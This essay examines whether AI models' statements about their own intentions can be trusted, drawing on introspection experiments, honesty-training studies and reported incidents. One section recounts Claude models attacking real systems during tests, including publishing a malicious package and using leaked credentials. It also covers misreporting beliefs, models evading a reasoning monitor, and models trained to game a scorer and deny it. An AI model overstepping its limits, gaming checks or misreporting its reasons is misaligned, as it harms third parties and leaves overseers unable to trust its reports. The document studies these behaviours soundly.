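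Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words to compare how often the model denied having meant the word under different conditions. Adding the matching concept reduced the rate of denial more than adding an unrelated one, so the model wasn't just reacting to interference. Adding the matching concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

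This is good evidence of causal access. Only the model's state before the word appeared was different, and the model's answer about its intention changed with it. Someone who had only the transcript would have had no reason to change their answer. The model's answer seems to depend at least partly on what it had been inclined to say, and not only on working out afterwards what would have been sensible. Lindsey suggests that an attention component compares the word in the transcript with the word the model had been about to produce. This check would be useful because users sometimes write part of a model's response themselves. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle, earlier than for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

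The same experiment shows how to fool the check. "I meant to say 'bread'" implies that the model was inclined to say the word and that this inclination produced it. After the injection, the model may have had something like that inclination, since Lindsey took the concept from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about the word. But Lindsey supplied the word. The model could check that the word matched its earlier state, and it treated the match as if the state had produced the word. A matching state isn't enough for people either. Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the weight on his rope, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally.

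When the model accepted the word, it also made up a story about why it had come to mind. In one of the two conversations Lindsey shows, the story was plausible and the model stated it confidently. In the other, about bread, the model began to explain but then backed away, apparently because the explanation was bizarre. So its answer about whether it had meant the word depended on an earlier state, but its explanation of why didn't describe anything that had happened. The clerk might get a similar mixture if she asked the bank's model whether it had meant to refuse someone and why.

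### Recognising text that someone else wrote

Lindsey asked about single words that usually made no sense. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted longer and more plausible text. They used GPT-5 to write 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as the choice between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those that the tested model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of the text was its own.

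Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and it never denied writing text that the researchers had not altered. Under the most favourable questioning, it recognised 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning. Several other models did no better than chance.

Recognising an insertion and departing from it were largely separate. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other, as these shares of its responses show.

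| Where the inserted text stood | Disowned the text but went along with it | Claimed the text but returned to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

In the right-hand column, the model's usual preference still shaped what it did, as if the inserted view wasn't its own, yet the model said it had written that view. In the middle column, the model knew or guessed that the words weren't its own and followed them anyway. So neither its behaviour nor its answer reliably predicts the other.

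Models also rarely raise the subject themselves. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change, and they seldom did. Some answers seem to reflect a model's willingness to take credit more than whether it wrote the work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful coding work than failed work, while Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work.

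When researchers inserted text describing seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of it. They had no comparable text that the model had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. A model might also disown such text because the content is out of character, which an outsider who knew the model could notice too. Wang and colleagues found that recognition depended heavily on style, which is visible to any reader. They didn't examine activations, so their results don't show how often models use the kind of check that Lindsey found.

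### Describing, forming and inventing an intention

Suppose the clerk asks the bank's model what it intends to do with an application, and it says it intends to refuse it. Its statement might describe an intention it already has or form a new one. If she asks what it intended an hour ago, it might also invent an intention it didn't have then.

| What the statement does | What has happened | How researchers could tell |
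|---|---|---|
| Describes an intention | The model was already in a state that leads to refusal, and this state produced the statement | Alter the state without changing the text, and see whether the statement changes and whether the decision changes in a separate run |
| Forms an intention | The model could have gone either way, and its later decision follows what it wrote | Start many runs from the same point, and see whether decisions follow whichever statement sampling produced |
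| Invents an intention | The model reports an earlier intention that it didn't have | See whether runs with the same earlier transcript give conflicting reports |

Lindsey's experiment comes close to the test for describing, but it covers only a single word and involves no later decision. Shkolnikov's experiment shows models forming something like an intention, because once a choice was in the transcript, their later answers were consistent with it. But when a model presented the number as one it had chosen earlier, it was also inventing an earlier intention. "My number is 7" can therefore be a poor report of the past and still a good prediction of what the model will say next. The test for inventing can show that at least one report is wrong when reports conflict, but it can't confirm reports that agree, because the model may always be inclined to invent the same thing.

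A model can also partly describe and partly form an intention in the same statement. If the application makes refusal 90 per cent likely, "I intend to refuse" mostly describes what the model was already likely to do, though saying it probably makes refusal likelier still. If refusal was 55 per cent likely, the statement does more to determine whether the model refuses. Ines may also make up her mind as she answers, and on McGeer's view she commits herself by saying what she intends. But she can usually tell whether she had decided before her colleague asked, while the secret-choice results suggest that a model can say "I had already decided" when it hadn't.

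Whether a model's statement forms a real intention depends on what the model does afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's influential theory that intentions are plans, which settle what to do, resist reconsideration and lead people to work out the means. A statement hardly qualifies if the model abandons it as soon as a user objects, but it has much of what Bratman requires if the model returns to it over a long task and fills in the steps, whether or not the model has a mind.

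Models that write reasoning or notes before they answer can have a plan of this kind before anyone asks about it. If the model had written "take option 8" in its notes before replying "DONE", its transcript would differ from one in which it had written "take option 3", and its later report could be true. If the software deleted the notes before the question came, the model would be in the same position as in Shkolnikov's game.

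A model that reads its own notes seems to be observing, and Anscombe excluded observation as a source of practical knowledge. On Schwenkler's reading, though, what the model knows by reading its plan could still be practical knowledge if the model uses it to guide what it does next. The model would know no more about its plan than anyone else who could read the notes. This helps the clerk, who can compare the plan with what the model does. She may find that the model wrote a plan and didn't follow it, much as Anna decided to end her affair but continued it.

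A model may also be wrong about who wrote a plan. Shkolnikov's models reported option 8 as their own choice because the prompt said it was, and Opus 4.5 failed to recognise most of the text that Wang and colleagues inserted, unless they questioned the model in the most favourable way. If the clerk finds "refuse anyone without payslips" in the model's notes, she can test whether the model acts on it, but she would need the software's records to be sure the model wrote it.

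## How far to trust what a model says about its intentions

A clerk who can't tell whether the bank's model wrote the plan in its notes could ask the model what it will do. If Ines said she would refuse the next application without payslips, Tom would normally believe her without checking. Whether the clerk should trust the model the same way depends partly on why Tom believes Ines.

### Evidence and assurance

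On the account Moran gives in his 2005 paper "Getting Told and Being Believed", Ines gives Tom an assurance when she tells him she will refuse applications without payslips. She takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this gives him a reason to believe her. If she then approves one, he has a complaint against her as well as a failed prediction. A rival account treats her words as evidence. People who say they will refuse an application usually do, so Tom can predict a refusal from her remark as he can predict rain from a falling barometer. Moran objects that evidence usually loses its value when someone has produced it on purpose. A handkerchief at a crime scene stops being a good clue once the detective learns that somebody left it for him to find. Ines's remark is also deliberate, yet Tom doesn't trust it any less for that.

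People can't rely much on an assurance about intentions from someone who doesn't know their own. In *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, Winokur (2022) discusses Shoemaker's argument that cooperation depends on people telling each other what they believe, want and intend. If people had to work out their intentions from their own behaviour, others could usually do it just as efficiently themselves. Charles Siewert adds that people who misdescribed their own attitudes would often contradict their stated justifications in how they acted, and that others would notice and trust them less. John Greco, whom Winokur also discusses, thinks the practice of giving reasons can survive as much error as people make in the rest of their thinking.

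Most philosophers who write about chatbots' statements treat them as closer to evidence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, shares Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that these statements are literally meaningless, but thinks people can still learn from them through make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and he learns where the town really is. Similarly, a user can pretend that a chatbot is telling her the capital of Burkina Faso and learn that it is Ouagadougou. Philosophers call such output quasi-testimony, and Mallory compares learning from it to learning from scientific instruments.

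In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) accept that pretending a chatbot makes claims can help people learn about the world, just as pretending that Italy is a boot helps them find Crotone. But they argue that the pretence doesn't work for apologies. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost him $130, and it replied that it was sorry and wanted to help make things right. Pretending that Copilot has apologised tells people nothing beyond the pretence, because an apology is an act that requires a speaker who can accept blame and undertake to do better.

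A statement of intention is partly a prediction and partly an undertaking. "I'll refuse it if the payslips are missing" predicts something the clerk can observe, so she can treat it as quasi-testimony and rely on it as far as the model's record allows. But if Magnus and colleagues are right about what chatbots lack, there is nobody to hold to the undertaking. The bank, however, can be held to its own assurances. If it tells applicants that their names play no part in its decisions, it should base that assurance on tests of the model rather than on what the model says about itself.

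### When a model's statement is evidence about the model

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence of its inner states. The statement has to be about the system that produces it, and the state it describes has to play a part in producing it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition, because it would sound the same if it were sunny.

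Šekrst turns these conditions into three tests for whether a self-report is admissible, a term borrowed from the courtroom:

1. The report stays the same when the question is reworded, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite.
2. The word "I" refers to the system under all of these wordings.
3. Either no stage of training selected texts that made this kind of statement the system's default, or the system demonstrably has causal access to the state it reports, which researchers must identify by something other than the reports themselves.

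The study applied these tests to what small open models say about being conscious. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large collection of general text like that used in OLMo 2's early training, and 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of dialogues that taught the model to act as an assistant. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the share of replies in which the model spoke as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent. Trained denials therefore fail these tests, as trained affirmations do.

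Developers also have strong reasons to train models to say that they have no hidden goals and would never discriminate. Such statements are likely to fail the third test unless someone shows that they depend on the model's state.

The first test must be applied carefully to intentions, because asking a model about its intention can lead it to form one. If the bank's model answers "refuse" to one wording of the question and "approve" to another, it may have formed a different intention each time. The clerk would have to check whether the model's decisions differ in the same way. A model's statement can also predict its behaviour well even if it is inadmissible as evidence about an inner state. This can happen when developers have trained the model's decisions to match its description of them.

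### Not knowing, misreporting and reciting

Suppose the model outputs, "I will judge the next applicant on income and credit history alone", and the applicant's name then changes the decision. The model may have had no information that names affect it, or it may have had that information and output something else. Or training may have made the model produce that sentence whatever its state.

| What went wrong | A check that could reveal it | What wouldn't help |
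|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Compare the statement with decisions on applications that differ only in the name | Rewarding honesty |
| The model knows and misreports | See whether the statement changes with the audience or the incentives, and whether the activations carry information that it denies | Giving the model more information about itself |
| Training fixed the statement | Reword the question, or change how the model decides and see whether the statement follows | Asking the same question many times |

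Changing the name will expose a false statement in any of these cases, but it won't show which case the clerk is dealing with, and the remedies differ. The model may need a different incentive if it is concealing how names influence it, but the same incentive would lead it to guess if it has no information about that influence.

The failures can also occur together. Developers may train a model so thoroughly to deny something that it repeats the denial even though the relevant information is still available elsewhere in its computation. And a model that gives a biased account of its situation may not represent the bias at all, in which case it doesn't know the truth about itself, but a lack of evidence isn't its only problem.

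### What Claude said while it attacked real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked the real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, acknowledging that the explanation had relied on what Claude said it believed.

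In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

The investigators first tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on a real system. They showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the results that way for only 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but something about the context kept it from doing so, or from writing it down.

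They then tested whether the model's stated belief explained its behaviour. They restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, as before. If it had gone ahead because it was confident it was in a simulation, it should have done so less often once it had doubts.

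However, when the investigators inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief about the simulation may therefore have mattered, even if it was weaker than the model professed. The model seems to have needed only to think that the systems might be simulated.

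The investigators also checked for misreporting. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when they described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it took the admission back in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge, lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, and said that it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine. The investigators had this conversation with a restarted copy, so it doesn't show whether the model would have kept its word. In the original run, the model took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number so that it could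 register an email account.

The evidence from activations was weaker. A tool that translates activations into prose described the environment as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's own text called it simulated. But such tools can confabulate too, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The checks show that the stated belief was unjustified and a poor explanation of what the model did, but they don't show whether the model was hiding a doubt or had reasoned itself out of one.

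In another of the incidents, the evidence better supported the model's stated reason. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but said the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. We would expect this if its assumption that the attack was authorised was among its reasons, though the assumption was reckless.

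The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, illustrates a difficulty with conditional intentions. Investigators asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated. Carrying on was consistent with its answer, because it had said only that it would stop if the target were real.

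The conditional statement seems to have been true. When the investigators prefilled the model's reasoning with a statement that the systems were real, it backed off within ten actions in every run. Without that statement, it did so in 5.5 per cent of runs. But the model had to judge whether the condition held, and it judged badly. While working out whether the internet was real, it read 31 per cent of the evidence as suggesting that it was, whereas a separate copy that saw the items one by one read 66 per cent that way. If the bank's model says it will refuse an application only when documents are missing, the clerk should also check how it decides that documents are missing.

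This model was more willing than Mythos 5 to admit to bias. It admitted at least some bias in every answer, and admitted it fully in 60 per cent of them. However, the question described the model as explaining away signs of a real system before asking whether that was biased, so a model could agree based on the question alone. In 28 per cent of answers, the model also changed its mind about where it was. These answers are more informative because the admission came with a change in its view of the evidence.

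A model's reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as human readers. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which checks models' chains of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Most reports of misconduct start from what a model did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what its testers had authorized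 in nine of 43 runs during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Investigators can establish from records that such things happened without asking the model, but the records alone can't show whether it misunderstood a restriction or understood it and went ahead. Investigators therefore still have to test the model's explanations, as they did after the earlier incidents.

### Training models to own up

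Researchers have tried to make self-reports more trustworthy by training models to report honestly. At OpenAI, Manas Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and that the trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. Separating the rewards removes one incentive to misreport, because a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. When a model confesses to breaking a rule, researchers can often confirm from the answer that it did, but this doesn't establish why.

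*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on only 770 examples of a model admitting factual errors it had made. The researchers then gave models a hidden objective in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, and questioned them after they had pursued it. The trained models almost always admitted to having a hidden objective and said what it was. Untrained models almost never did, and other language models acting as monitors did no better. The trained models still made honest admissions when the prompt told them to keep the objective secret and gave them a false one to offer instead.

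This is a striking result about willingness to disclose, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the model could read the objective in its own prompt. The researchers had written the objective, so they could verify that the model described it correctly. They would still need to test whether the objective produced a particular action, which they could do by removing it and seeing whether the model still acted the same way.

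Dietz and colleagues tried to uncover tendencies that aren't written in the prompt. They trained a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, which stays off while a model answers, so training it can't alter the answers. The software then switches the adapter on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used for training. It was given the model's answers with and without instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, information an outside reviewer wouldn't have had.

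They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
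| The trained model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The written reviews often named the quirk. One attributed the model's mention of a country's population to a scoring system that favoured such details. That explanation may be correct, but a model that knew which quirks it had learned could infer it from the population figure in the answer. The ordinary Llama model didn't know the list of quirks. To show that the persona had traced the cause of a particular answer, researchers would have to compare it with an outsider that knew the list.

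Comparing two versions of the method also suggests that the persona relied less on the original computation than one might think. In the first, the adapter was on while the model reprocessed the whole conversation, which altered its activations. In the second, the adapter came on only when the review began, so the persona could use the activations behind the original answer. If those activations were the persona's main source of knowledge, the second version should have done better, but it averaged 84.8 or 87.3 per cent, depending on the training data, while the first averaged 96.0.

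Dietz and colleagues estimated the contribution of self-knowledge in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They exchanged the system prompts of biased and unbiased answers, so that a reviewer relying on the prompt would go wrong. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points when Gemma had trained on and was reviewing its own answers, and by 4.5 points when the answers came from a Qwen model. Gemma can't have had any memory of producing Qwen's answers, so they attribute the difference to its own earlier reasoning:

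$$9.2 - 4.5 = 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

They call the estimate approximate. Gemma's answers may also have reflected the prompts more or less clearly than Qwen's did, which would affect the result even if neither model had any self-knowledge.

The method was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless the training covered them. The researchers suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, an honest persona would have had nothing to reveal. The same could be true of the bank's model if a name changed its scores but the model didn't represent the name as a reason for refusal.

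### What an admission of bias is worth

Suppose the bank's developers use such training to make the model report when an applicant's name decided a refusal. The clerk checks 100 refusals by resubmitting the applications under other names, and again finds that the name decided ten of them.

| | Model admits that the name decided | Model cites income |
|---|---|---|
| The name decided | 6 | 4 |
| Income decided | 3 | 87 |

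This time the explanation changes the clerk's initial estimate of 10 per cent:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{admission}) = \frac{6}{6+3} \approx 67\%, \qquad P(\text{name} \mid \text{income}) = \frac{4}{4+87} \approx 4\%.$$

The admission is informative, even though it came from training, because the model is 18 times as likely to make it when the name decided the outcome (6 in 10) as when income did (3 in 90). By Šekrst's standard, it would not yet be admissible as evidence of an inner state, because the model might be reacting to the visible name and the borderline figures, as an outsider could. The clerk can still use it as she would an instrument with known error rates.

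For a user, such as an applicant who has been refused, an admission is a good reason to ask for another review. The explanation "income" should reassure some applicants much more than others. Suppose again that 25 of the 100 have names that can count against them. All ten of the refusals that names decided are among these 25, and so are four of the explanations that wrongly cite income. If the three false admissions also went to this group, it received 12 correct explanations citing income, and if none of them did, it received 15. The chance that the name decided is then between

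$$\frac{4}{4+15} \approx 21\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{4}{4+12} = 25\%.$$

For the other 75 applicants it is zero. An applicant with a disfavoured name who hears that her income was too low should therefore not take 4 per cent as her own chance. She can't work out any of these figures from the conversation, because they come from the clerk's resubmissions.

An auditor can use the admissions to decide where to look. Rechecking the nine refusals that came with an admission would uncover six of the ten bad ones, whereas nine chosen at random would uncover about one. To find the remaining four, she would have to go through the 91 refusals that the model attributed to income. She can also estimate how common the problem is in a new batch without rechecking it. If a share $p$ of refusals depends on names, the share $a$ that comes with an admission should be

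$$a = 0.6\,p + \tfrac{1}{30}(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a - 1/30}{0.6 - 1/30}.$$

Fifteen admissions in 100 refusals would suggest that names decided about 21 of the refusals. This estimate holds only if the model's admission rates haven't changed, so she has to recheck a sample from time to time. An admission is also weaker evidence when the problem is rarer. If names decided only one refusal in 100 and the rates were the same, an admission would be right about 15 per cent of the time.

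The developers can learn the most, because they can rerun decisions, retrain the model and intervene on its activations. They can test whether the model admits bias because the name influenced its decision or only because the application contains a certain kind of name. To do this, they remove the name's influence on the decision but leave the name in the application. If the model still admits bias as often as before, it was responding to the name itself.

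Developers can also make a model's admissions of bias useless as evidence by penalising every one. The model may stop admitting bias while still basing refusals on names. Its explanations alone would then look the same as if the developers had removed the bias. Developers should therefore measure bias by changing the names and checking whether the refusals change, and they should keep admissions out of any score they train the model to improve.

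The nine admissions don't show how often the model does what it says it will do, so a promise to ignore names in future has to be tested separately. The developers would have to collect the model's promises, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and count how often the decisions match. They should include pairs close to the borderline, where a name is most likely to change the decision, and some in which the promise was made many steps earlier in the conversation. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.
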